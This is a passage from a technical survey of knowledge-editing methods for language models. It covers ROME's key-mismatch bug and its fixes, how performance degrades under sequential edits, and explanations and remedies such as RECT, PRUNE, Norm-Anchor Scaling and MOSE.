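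Yang and colleagues built the HardEdit dataset to give other researchers more cases of this kind. Most of the hard subjects for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were single common words at the start of the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 write false statements in that form, such as "France is famous for the Pyramids". Of 1,392 distinct statements, they kept the 469 that each made GPT-2 XL collapse after one ROME edit. Applying these edits in sequence damaged almost every model they tried. Constrained fine-tuning, which had not made GPT-J collapse before, raised its perplexity to 2,109. The exception was again MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where perplexity peaked at 545 but only about 1.3% of the edits succeeded.

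The selection makes HardEdit a severe test, but it also ties the dataset to ROME's flaws. About two thirds of the generated statements did not cause a collapse, so a short, familiar subject at the start of a prompt is not always enough. Some of these subjects may have been split into several tokens, which affects the risk of collapse.

### Two keys where there should have been one

The explanation came from two papers later in 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. Call the key that ROME averages over short random texts the prefixed key, $k$. The code also computed an unprefixed key, $k_u$, from the prompt on its own. ROME's formula calls for $k$ throughout, but the code mixed the two:

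$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k_u}.$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is $k^TC^{-1}k$, which is positive for any non-zero key because $C$ is an invertible matrix of second moments. With two different keys, the denominator can be near zero or negative.

Yang and colleagues measured the fraction's numerator and denominator separately, for the hard cases and for 1,000 ordinary ones. The figures are averages of the numerator's norm and the denominator's absolute value.

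| | Numerator, hard | Numerator, ordinary | Denominator, hard | Denominator, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 168.55 | 79.91 | 0.04 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | 140.27 | 88.69 | 0.04 | 12.78 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4.57 | 16.52 | 0.01 | 2.63 |

In every model, the denominator is more than 200 times smaller for the hard cases, and dividing by such a small number makes the weight change enormous. The numerators differ by at most a factor of four, and for Llama-2 the hard cases have the smaller one.

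The two-dimensional example from earlier shows the effect. There, $W$ was the identity matrix, $C^{-1}k$ was $(0.25, 1)$, the new value $v_*$ was $(3, 1)$ and the denominator was 1.25. Suppose the code now uses the mismatched key $k_u = (1, -0.2375)$. The denominator becomes

$$0.25 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.2375) = 0.0125,$$

which is 100 times too small. The gap between the new value and the old one also changes, to $(3, 1) - (1, -0.2375) = (2, 1.2375)$, and the update is

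$$\frac{1}{0.0125}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1.2375\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}40 & 160\\ 24.75 & 99\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct update had 0.4 and 1.6 in its first row and zeros in its second. The first row is now exactly 100 times too large, and the second row is nonzero only because the gap was measured from the wrong key. The output for an ordinary input with key $(1, 0)$ should have shifted by 0.4 in the first coordinate, but it now shifts by 40 in that coordinate and 24.75 in the other.

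The faulty update still makes the intended edit. Multiplying it by $k_u$ gives $(2, 1.2375)$, exactly the gap, so the new matrix sends $k_u$ to $v_*$. This holds for any pair of keys, because the denominator cancels. The usual reliability test gives the model the bare prompt, whose key is $k_u$, which would explain why ROME could pass it with an edit that ruined everything else.

### Why the first word of a prompt is different

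The code mixed the keys $k$ and $k_u$ in every edit, but they were usually similar enough for this to do little harm. They differed greatly when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Spain is located in". In such prompts, $k_u$ is the key of the first token in the text, whereas the random texts used to compute $k$ always place the subject later.

A recent reproduction in *KnowledgeDebugger* tests separately whether the edited subject is a single token and whether it opens the prompt. An edit to GPT-2 XL that moved China to Antarctica met both conditions and raised perplexity fifty-fold. An edit about Sri Lanka did no damage because the name takes more than one token, even though it opened the prompt. An edit to "The capital of Germany is", where the subject is one token but comes later, also did no damage.

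Yang and colleagues suspect that the first token's key is unusual because that token has no earlier tokens to attend to. In the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can also attend to later ones, they found no difference between the first token and the rest. The signal that marks a token's position also has some effect. When they gave the first token the second token's position signal, the average perplexity of the collapsed GPT-2 XL models fell from 19,878 to 1,398, but GPT-J hardly improved.

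They also found that first tokens have nearly the same key regardless of the word. At the layer ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the average distance of first-token keys from their common centre was 0.58, while later-token keys averaged 13.9 from theirs. This difference did not appear before the eighth layer.

Research on unusually large activations suggests what the model is doing. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries in the hidden states of many models are thousands of times larger than the typical entry and hardly vary with the input. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. They seem to serve as constants that later layers rely on. Setting four of them to zero in Llama-2 7B cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing. *A Single Layer to Explain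 Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a newer model, where the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input once it has passed one early layer. If GPT-2 XL also uses the first position to hold a constant, the hidden state there may contain little information by the middle layers that distinguishes Spain from France.

Llama-2 7B does not have this problem because its software puts a special start token before every text, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all collapsed on the cases that had broken the GPT models.

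Llama-2's own 21 hard cases follow another pattern. Most of their subjects end in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." or "Bandai Co., Ltd.", and Yang and colleagues do not explain these cases. Massive activations may help explain them, since Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2 7B these also occur at the first period or line break in a text. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the start token takes over the first word's massive activation, but the first period keeps its own. The period in "Jr." would then have an unusual key in the bare prompt, and a more ordinary one if the random text in front already contained a period. This would produce the same mismatch, but the explanation is inferred from separate experiments, and none of these papers tests it directly.

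### What the repair restored

Yang and colleagues' C-ROME and Gupta and colleagues' r-ROME fix this by using the prefixed key throughout. C-ROME ended the collapses. The table gives the highest perplexity that any single edit caused.

| | Unedited | ROME, hard cases | C-ROME, hard cases | ROME, ordinary cases | C-ROME, ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 70.3 |
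| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 | 36.7 | 33.6 |

The correction also slightly reduced the worst damage from ordinary edits. Across 5,000 single edits to GPT-J, r-ROME raised the score for neighbouring subjects from 75.8% to 80.6% and generalization from 96.3% to 99.1%, with almost no loss of reliability. It made little difference on GPT-2 XL. Some of the side effects that earlier studies attributed to ROME on GPT-J may therefore have come from the faulty code rather than the method.

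Gupta and colleagues also tried the opposite fix, p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key everywhere. It also avoided collapse, but its edits generalized less well than r-ROME's. The gap was clearest on GPT-2 XL, where p-ROME scored 88.7% on generalization and r-ROME scored 95.8%. This supports the original reason for averaging over random texts.

C-ROME prevents the collapse, but most of the hard edits still fail. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 5.2% of its hard cases, GPT-J in 30.6% and Llama-2 in 18.7%, although reliability on ordinary cases was above 90%. C-ROME stores the new value under the prefixed key, but a prompt that begins with the subject produces a different key, so the model doesn't retrieve the value.

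Yang and colleagues therefore also put random text in front of the test prompts. Reliability on the hard cases rose to 100% for both GPT models, but generalization stayed at 17% for GPT-2 XL and 33% for GPT-J. The added text did not help Llama-2, where reliability was 12.7%. This is also evidence against the period as a full explanation of the Llama-2 cases, since random text containing a period should have rescued those edits. In practice, a maintainer would have to add text before any prompt that begins with an edited subject, which is awkward, though a fixed start token might serve the same purpose.

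### Which failures were not the code's fault

The sudden collapse after one ROME edit was caused by a coding fault, and it disappears when the code uses one key throughout. ROME also can't write some facts for a bare prompt, and this is a limit of the method itself. If all first tokens have nearly the same key at the edited layer, no change to that layer's matrix can move Spain to Antarctica in a prompt that starts with "Spain" without having nearly the same effect on one that starts with "France". Using the unprefixed key, as p-ROME does, wouldn't help, because by the formula for side effects the new value would reach the first token of almost any text at nearly full strength. Editing an earlier layer, before the keys converge, might avoid this.

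The mismatch also doesn't explain the failures of other methods. MEND and constrained fine-tuning don't use ROME's formula, and they ruined Llama-2 within 107 ordinary edits. MEMIT's collapse on the hard sequences remains unexplained. Even a single edit can break a model without the mismatch. Yang and colleagues tried the knowledge-neuron method on the first thousand CounterFact records and saw frequent collapses in all three models.

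Edits made with r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, still cause damage that accumulates. After 5,000 sequential edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer for 97.9% of the edited facts with r-ROME, compared with 62.4% with the original code. But the score for neighbouring subjects was only 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and Gupta and colleagues report that performance on other tasks still declines at this scale.

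## How much performance is lost as edits accumulate?

Most editing methods that change a model's weights ruin the model within a few hundred sequential edits, and some do so within ten. The loss is often gradual at first, so a model that appears to work normally after 20 edits can be useless after 200. AlphaEdit, a newer method that confines each change to directions the model hardly uses when processing ordinary text, allows many more edits on some models before they fail, but it still damages facts it was not meant to change.

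### The first tests on ordinary tasks

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested edited models on facts. Early that year, two groups independently began to give edited models ordinary language tasks. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B with facts from ZsRE, using knowledge neurons, ROME, MEND and MEMIT. They then tried the models on eight tasks that had nothing to do with the edits:

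- school arithmetic problems
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- answering questions from memory
- answering questions about a passage
- choosing the next line of a dialogue
- summarizing chats
- picking out names
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones

A single edit with knowledge neurons brought the scores on all eight tasks close to zero. ROME's scores fluctuated and fell as edits accumulated, rather than collapsing at once. Models edited with MEND and MEMIT usually did worse as the batch of edits grew. Solving for many facts jointly therefore reduces the damage but does not eliminate it.

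Gu and colleagues also measured how much ROME changed the weights of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 20% of the weights had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. ROME's coding fault probably had little effect on these results, because it affects prompts that open with the subject, and ZsRE's prompts are questions, which seldom do.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

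The second group, Gupta and colleagues, who discovered the disabling edits, drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records and made the edits in each sample one after another. Along the way they checked whether new edits worked, whether the model still gave the new answers from earlier edits, and how well it did on four classification tasks. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit was meant to change an earlier one, and the loss of an earlier edit was a side effect, just like a wrong answer about a neighbouring subject.

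With ROME on GPT-J, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the score for neighbouring subjects fell steadily, some earlier edits disappeared, and the task scores slowly declined. Gupta and colleagues call this gradual forgetting. Then a single disabling edit wiped out almost all the earlier edits and the model's ability to do any of the tasks. They call this catastrophic forgetting. The coding fault explains the catastrophic forgetting in ROME, but the gradual forgetting remains in the corrected version.

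MEMIT also went through both phases, although it doesn't share ROME's fault. Applied to GPT-J one edit at a time, it failed suddenly after about 1,400 edits. Until then, it had lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and task scores had held up, though fewer of its edits had worked in the first place. GPT-2 XL did worse under MEMIT and lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before the sudden failure. Constrained fine-tuning never failed suddenly, but it lost edits so quickly that the model held only a handful of earlier ones at any time. MEND lost earlier edits almost immediately.

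Each task in these tests had only 200 examples, so a drop of a few points could be noise, but the broad pattern is too large to be noise.

### A few dozen edits for most methods

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* extended the tests to newer models and harder benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that Gu and colleagues had used. On Llama-2 7B, most methods preserved the scores with fewer than 20 edits, but the knowledge neurons method ruined the model in fewer than ten. ROME caused a sharp decline in scores after the first few dozen edits, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, preserved them through hundreds.

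The paper contradicts itself about MEND. One passage lists MEND with ROME among the methods that degrade the model, but others list it with PMET among the methods that preserve the model. Other tests that apply MEND edits in sequence support the claim that it degrades the model.

Arithmetic, reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge declined at roughly the same rate. But GPT-2 XL lost paraphrase recognition early, which suggests that abilities don't always decline together and that a maintainer can't rely on one benchmark to infer the rest.

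After the longest sequences, 10,000 edits made one at a time with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to every input with an empty string or random characters, which the paper calls the muting effect. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the score for neighbouring subjects fell by only about ten points. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that making the edits one by one causes much of the damage.

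Instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow requests, did slightly better after editing than their base models. Under most methods both lost about the same amount of performance, but the instruction-tuned models lost it more slowly, most clearly under MEMIT.

Editing also changed scores on the paper's two safety benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it can recognise hateful statements. Scores fell after a few dozen edits, even in instruction-tuned models, but with many of the methods they rose again at 100 edits. The paper suggests that the models may have been badly damaged by then, in which case the higher scores were a symptom of the damage. Anyone who uses editing to remove unsafe behaviour should therefore check general abilities alongside the safety score.

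### Do larger models hold up better?

Two studies from 2024 reach opposite conclusions. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* compared six models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The larger models declined more slowly when edited with ROME, but size made no difference with MEMIT. Only the ROME results therefore support the paper's general conclusion that larger models suffer fewer side effects.

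In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that larger models lose more performance. They made 300 MEMIT edits, one at a time, and tested the models on arithmetic, summarization, question answering and inference between sentences. Scores for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, were largely unchanged, while those for LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B fell to nearly zero.

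The Pythia comparison is better evidence about the effect of size because it compares models from one family. GPT-2 XL and the two LLaMA models differ in age, design and training data as well as size, and any of these could explain the result. GPT-2 XL is also a much weaker model, so its scores on these tasks had less room to fall. Fewer of its edits may also have taken effect, as in the hard sequence that Yang and colleagues tried.

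Gupta and colleagues also found that GPT-J kept its task scores under MEMIT for longer than the smaller GPT-2 XL did. Overall, there is some evidence that larger models lose less performance under ROME, and little reason to think that size itself makes the damage worse.

### From one edit to more than a thousand

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough recent evidence in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using freely generated answers rather than teacher forcing. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each reply agreed with the correct answer. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 96% of a random sample of 250 replies.

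The single-edit test averaged the results of 100 edits, each made on a fresh copy of the model. The ten-edit test split the same 100 facts into ten sequences of ten. The longest sequence covered the study's whole ZsRE set of more than 1,000 facts. The table gives reliability ("new") and locality ("unrelated") for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both in percent. The unedited model scored 3% on the new facts and 14% on the unrelated questions.

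| Edits | AlphaEdit, new | AlphaEdit, unrelated | MEMIT, new | MEMIT, unrelated | ROME, new | ROME, unrelated | MEND, new | MEND, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 13 | 79 | 10 | 80 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
| 10 | 83 | 13 | 74 | 9 | 73 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 83 | 11 | 73 | 9 | 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 83 | 11 | 75 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 84 | 13 | 73 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 80 | 11 | 71 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
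| 1,000 | 74 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated scores look low even before editing because Ren and colleagues, like most earlier studies, compare each reply with the dataset's answer rather than the original model's. The unedited model got only 14% of these questions right, so a model unharmed by editing would score roughly 14. A score of 8 means the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers, and a score of 0 means it lost all of them.

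ROME failed between 20 and 50 edits. MEMIT failed later and with less warning. After 500 edits, its reliability was still 71% and its locality was no worse than after one edit, but both had fallen to zero by 1,000 edits. A maintainer who checked only these two scores every 500 edits would not have noticed a problem until the model was already useless.

These breaking points don't carry over to other setups. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits on GPT-J, but Ma and colleagues reported that it brought LLaMA-2 7B's scores on their tasks close to zero by 100 edits. ROME ruined Llama-3.1 within 50 edits here, but Yang and colleagues found that it left Llama-2 7B almost intact after 107 ordinary CounterFact edits. The models, edited facts and settings all differ, and none of these studies separates their effects. Maintainers would have to test their own model to find its limit.

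Ren and colleagues also tested two larger models, and the extra size did not prevent the losses. A single ROME edit to Qwen3-14B worked 68% of the time, but after the full sequence the model gave only 0.1% of the new answers. On Llama-2-13B, MEMIT's success rate fell from 33% to zero. AlphaEdit still had 28% reliability on that model, but its locality fell from 12.6% to 2.4%. The sequential tests described here stop at 14 billion weights, so they don't show how models much larger than that would respond.

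### Reasoning after 10 and 100 edits

Ren and colleagues tested whether editing harms reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They used five sets of mathematics problems, including sets from the AIME and AMC competitions, and three broader benchmarks of science and general knowledge. One of the editing methods was RECT, a remedy by Gu and colleagues that discards the relatively small weight changes in an edit. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

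| | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Broader tests, 10 edits | Broader tests, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| ROME | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0.0 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 |

The broader tests are multiple-choice, so random guessing would score well above zero. A score of zero means the model no longer produces usable answers. Models edited with MEND scored zero by the tenth edit, and those edited with ROME or RECT did by the hundredth.

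RECT's loss in mathematics after ten edits is probably overstated. Nearly all of it comes from the AMC problems, where accuracy fell from 68.7% to 33.0%. The lower figure matches RECT's score on AIME 2024 to the second decimal, so it may be a copying error. On the other four sets, RECT stayed within about three points of the unedited model.

AlphaEdit's averages barely changed. Its largest loss was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where accuracy fell from 28.8% to 24.8% after 100 edits. The questions have four options each, so the unedited model was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

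New facts were harder to establish in the reasoning model. A single AlphaEdit edit worked 43% of the time, about half as often as on Llama-3.1. In one case, the edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert", as intended, but then rejected the name and settled on Clovis I, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. In other cases, the model invented an explanation to fit the new answer or strayed from the question.

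### How AlphaEdit can preserve reasoning and still lose facts

Editing Llama-3.1 with AlphaEdit on the full ZsRE sequence lowered its locality score from 14.3% to 8.4% but raised its portability score from 3.7% to 8.6%. The low portability score shows that the new facts seldom carried over to related conclusions. It does not reflect a loss of ability, since the unedited model scored even lower.

A method can lose two fifths of the unrelated facts and leave mathematical ability intact partly because the reasoning tests stopped at 100 edits, while on Llama-3.1 the clearest drop in locality came after 500. Ren and colleagues do not report reasoning scores after 1,000 edits, so AlphaEdit's good reasoning results may not hold as edits accumulate.

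Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because a single AlphaEdit edit to the reasoning model had already lowered locality from 15.5% to 13.5%, and a sequence of edits lowered it to 8.0%. The tests also differ. A mathematics problem contains most of the facts needed to solve it, and solving it takes skills that the model uses on a lot of ordinary text. AlphaEdit tries to protect the directions that such text uses most. Answering a locality question takes one rarely used fact, the question often has the same form as the edited ones, and a small shift may be enough to replace one name with another. This explanation fits the method's design, but these experiments didn't test it directly.

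The size of the loss also depends on which unrelated questions researchers ask. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, a similar model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only about two points after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, a much smaller relative loss. On another dataset, Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1 with a sequence of false facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, and locality fell from 30.2% to 1.3%. They tested reasoning only after shorter sequences, so it's unclear whether the model could still do arithmetic after the full sequence.

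A stricter test measured how many answers to unrelated questions stayed identical, token for token. The share was 20.7% after one AlphaEdit edit and 1.3% after the full sequence. This test overstates the damage because it counts harmless rewording as a change, but such rewording would matter to someone whose software depends on the exact output. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, kept every answer identical.

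AlphaEdit's resilience also depends on the model and the settings. The method penalizes large weight changes. On Llama-3.1, raising the penalty strength from 1 to 10 increased reliability after the full ZsRE sequence from 37% to 67%, but reduced reliability for single edits from 87% to 65%. On Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, sequential editing left the scores at or near zero at both penalty strengths. AlphaEdit's good results on reasoning come from a model built on Llama-3.1, so they don't show that the method is safe in general.

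### Events, concepts and long passages

All of the edits discussed so far replaced one short answer with another. Real updates are often more complicated, and the evidence suggests that they reduce performance more.

A news event usually changes several facts at once. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each event into separate facts and then edited those into the model, so the number of events understates the number of weight changes. On Llama-3.1, AlphaEdit lowered locality from 56.7% to 40.6% after a single event and to 20.0% after the full sequence. ROME and RECT scored zero after the full sequence.

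Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. After only 20 edits, locality was 36% and the model answered 6.5% of open questions correctly. After 200, locality was 5% and the model answered none correctly. Both scores fell faster than they did when ROME edited ordinary facts. The edits also tended to change a concept's definition without changing which examples the model assigned to that concept.

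One key and one value can't hold a whole paragraph, so existing methods split long passages into chunks and edit at the last token of each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManiEdit* that these tokens are often poor places to edit, because their keys resemble those of ordinary text. As with ROME, an edit at an unusual key disturbs ordinary text less, so ManiEdit splits the passage at tokens whose keys have a large $k^T C^{-1} k$, the denominator in ROME's formula. It also penalizes shifts on ordinary text and steers each new edit away from the keys of earlier ones.

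Liu and colleagues applied 500 long edits in sequence and tested the models on six general tasks. With ManiEdit, performance on most of the tasks stayed within 1% to 2% of the unedited model's. All the other methods they tested collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. Liu and colleagues developed ManiEdit, so an independent comparison would be useful, especially to check whether they tuned the other methods equally well. The limit of 100 to 200 edits also isn't directly comparable with the limits for short facts, because each long passage supplies several keys and so places a much greater demand on the edited weights.

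## Why do small weight changes damage unrelated behaviour?

An edit to a weight matrix cannot be perfectly isolated if ordinary text uses every direction of the key space. Suppose the keys $q_1, \dots, q_m$ come from ordinary text and together span the space. The edited key is then some mixture of them, $k = a_1q_1 + \dots + a_mq_m$, and for any weight change $\Delta$,

$$\Delta k = a_1\,\Delta q_1 + \dots + a_m\,\Delta q_m.$$

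The left side can't be zero, because the edit has to change the output for $k$. At least one term on the right must then be nonzero, so the output for some ordinary input must change. This always applies to ROME, because its formula uses $C^{-1}$, which exists only when the recorded keys span the space. MEMIT uses the same $C$. The only way to avoid such changes is to find directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which is the idea behind null-space projection.

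The unavoidable shift is small, though. The formula for side effects gives the typical shift on ordinary text as the gap between the new and old values, divided by $\sqrt{k^TC^{-1}k}$. In GPT-J, $k^TC^{-1}k$ averages 16,384, so an edit with a typical key moves ordinary outputs by about 1/128 of the gap. A thousand such shifts would add up to about a quarter of one gap if their directions were random, and to nearly eight gaps if they all pointed the same way. Many models fail well before a thousand edits, so random accumulation probably doesn't fully explain the damage. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most come with a remedy that partly tests the explanation.

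### Overfitting to the edited facts

Gu and colleagues, who ran the early tests on eight ordinary tasks, blame edits that change the weights too much and so overfit the new fact. Their remedy, RECT, compares each entry of the update with the weight it changes:

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|.$$

RECT keeps a fixed percentage of the entries of the update, those with the largest relative change $\delta_{ij}$, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an edit would change a weight of 0.50 by 0.05 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.02. The relative changes are 10% and 200%, so RECT would drop the first change before the second, although the first is larger in absolute terms. The reasoning is that a few large relative changes encode the new fact and the others mostly cause side effects.

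Gu and colleagues found that RECT reduced the loss of performance on general tasks and kept over 94% of the editing performance, but the benefit doesn't last through long sequences of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,000 CounterFact edits made in rounds of 100. On GPT-2 XL, RECT ended with 86.5% reliability, compared with 70.6% for MEMIT. On LLaMA-3 8B, however, performance on general tasks had fallen close to zero by 3,000 edits with both methods.

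RECT keeps the largest relative weight changes and discards the smaller ones. Its success shows that an edit can work without some of its changes, but it doesn't show that the large changes cause the harm, which is the diagnosis behind the method.

### A rising condition number

The other explanations use singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

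$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T.$$

The matrix multiplies the part of an input along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs it along $u_i$. The directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. For example, the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 1, so it stretches inputs threefold along one axis and leaves them unchanged along the other. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 3 here.

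Ma and colleagues argue that a high condition number makes stored facts fragile. They ask how far an unrelated key $k$ would have to move, after an edit, for the layer to return its old value. If the required movement is $\Delta k$, the main part of their bound is roughly

$$\frac{\|\Delta k\|}{\|k\|} \;\lesssim\; \kappa\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}.$$

The full bound has more terms, all of which grow with the condition number $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 3, a 1% change in the weights requires a movement of at most about 3% of the key's length. If $\kappa$ is 300, the bound for the same change is three times the key's length. Each edit raises $\kappa$, so on this account later edits can do more harm than earlier ones, which would explain why performance falls slowly at first and then quickly.

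In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest singular value of the edited matrix kept growing over a sequence of edits, while the smallest hardly changed. Ma and colleagues traced the growth to the accumulated update, the sum of all the weight changes so far. The table gives the largest singular value of the accumulated update.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
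| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks only the oversized singular values of the accumulated update. If one of them, $\hat\sigma$, exceeds the largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$ of the original matrix, PRUNE replaces it with

$$\sigma_{\max} + \log_\alpha \hat\sigma - \log_\alpha \sigma_{\max},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strong the restraint is. For example, with $\sigma_{\max} = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$, a value of 640 shrinks to 16.

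The 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT had ruined LLaMA-2 7B. Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE only once, after the last edit, and it brought the model's scores on general tasks back close to the unedited model's, while the model still gave the new answers. This is good evidence that a few oversized components of the update caused most of the damage. When Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of 200 concepts, PRUNE raised locality from 5% to 47% and accuracy on open questions from zero to 22%.

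The bound is weaker evidence, because it limits how large the disturbance could be but gives little indication of its actual size. The growth in singular values also matches the timing of the collapse only loosely. MEMIT's largest singular value was only 23 after 100 edits, although the model had already failed by then in the ZsRE tests. The comparison is rough because the singular values come from CounterFact edits, but collapse may not require a value as extreme as 935.

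PRUNE also has limits in practice. MEND ruined the model within ten edits, and PRUNE extended this only to 20.

### Values and weights that enlarge each other

If the smallest singular value stays fixed, the condition number rises only because the largest one does, which means the matrix itself is getting bigger. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain this growth as a feedback loop. They measure the matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the simplest form of the ROME update, with the identity matrix in place of $C$, the change is

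$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_{new} - v_{old})\,k^T}{\|k\|^2}, \qquad v_{old} = Wk.$$

Expanding the square of $W + \Delta W$ gives

$$\|W + \Delta W\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \frac{2\,v_{old}^T(v_{new} - v_{old}) + \|v_{new} - v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2} = \|W\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The weight matrix $W$ grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one, $Wk$. The search for a new value starts from $Wk$, so a larger matrix also leads to longer new values. Liu and colleagues measured both lengths during editing and found that their squares rise roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, with the new values rising faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the expected squared norm of the matrix by about the same factor, slightly more than 1.

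If each edit multiplied the squared norm by 1.01, the norm would be only 28% larger after 50 edits but twelve times as large after 500. This matches the pattern of slow decline followed by sudden failure. During MEMIT editing of Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly, as expected if growth is exponential.

The remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, fixes the length of every new value before the edit writes it into the matrix. Liu and colleagues make some trial edits on the unedited model and compute the root-mean-square length $\tau$ of the new values. During editing, they replace each new value $\hat v$ with

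$$v_{new} = \tau\,\frac{\hat v}{\|\hat v\|}.$$

The remedy keeps the direction of each new value vector but stops its length from growing with the matrix. Under the same approximations, the matrix's norm then has an upper limit. The remedy was tested on Llama-3 8B by making CounterFact edits one at a time and recording when the editing score collapsed.

| Editing method | Edits before collapse | With Norm-Anchor Scaling |
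|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in 20,877 |

The anchors don't simply make each edit weaker. For single edits on a fresh model, reliability was unchanged with MEMIT and one point higher with AlphaEdit. Even among the quarter of edits that the rescaling shortened most, MEMIT lost only 0.8 points of reliability and 2.8 of generalization.

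Anchoring the values delayed collapse by a factor of more than three, which shows that norm growth contributes to it. But MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits with anchored values, so either something else also contributes or the anchors control the growth less well than the theory predicts. Editing also damaged unrelated facts in models that did not collapse. After the full sequence with anchors, Llama-3 had 98% reliability, but its score for neighbouring subjects had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%.

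### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, avoid growth altogether. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths:

$$W' = RW, \qquad R^TR = I.$$

Multiplying by $R$ turns each output direction $u_i$ into $Ru_i$ but leaves every singular value unchanged. The norm and condition number therefore stay the same after any number of such edits.

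To find $R$, MOSE uses the same two goals as MEMIT. With old keys in $K_0$, the keys of the new facts in $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$, it minimizes

$$\lambda\,\|RWK_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|RWK_1 - V_1\|^2.$$

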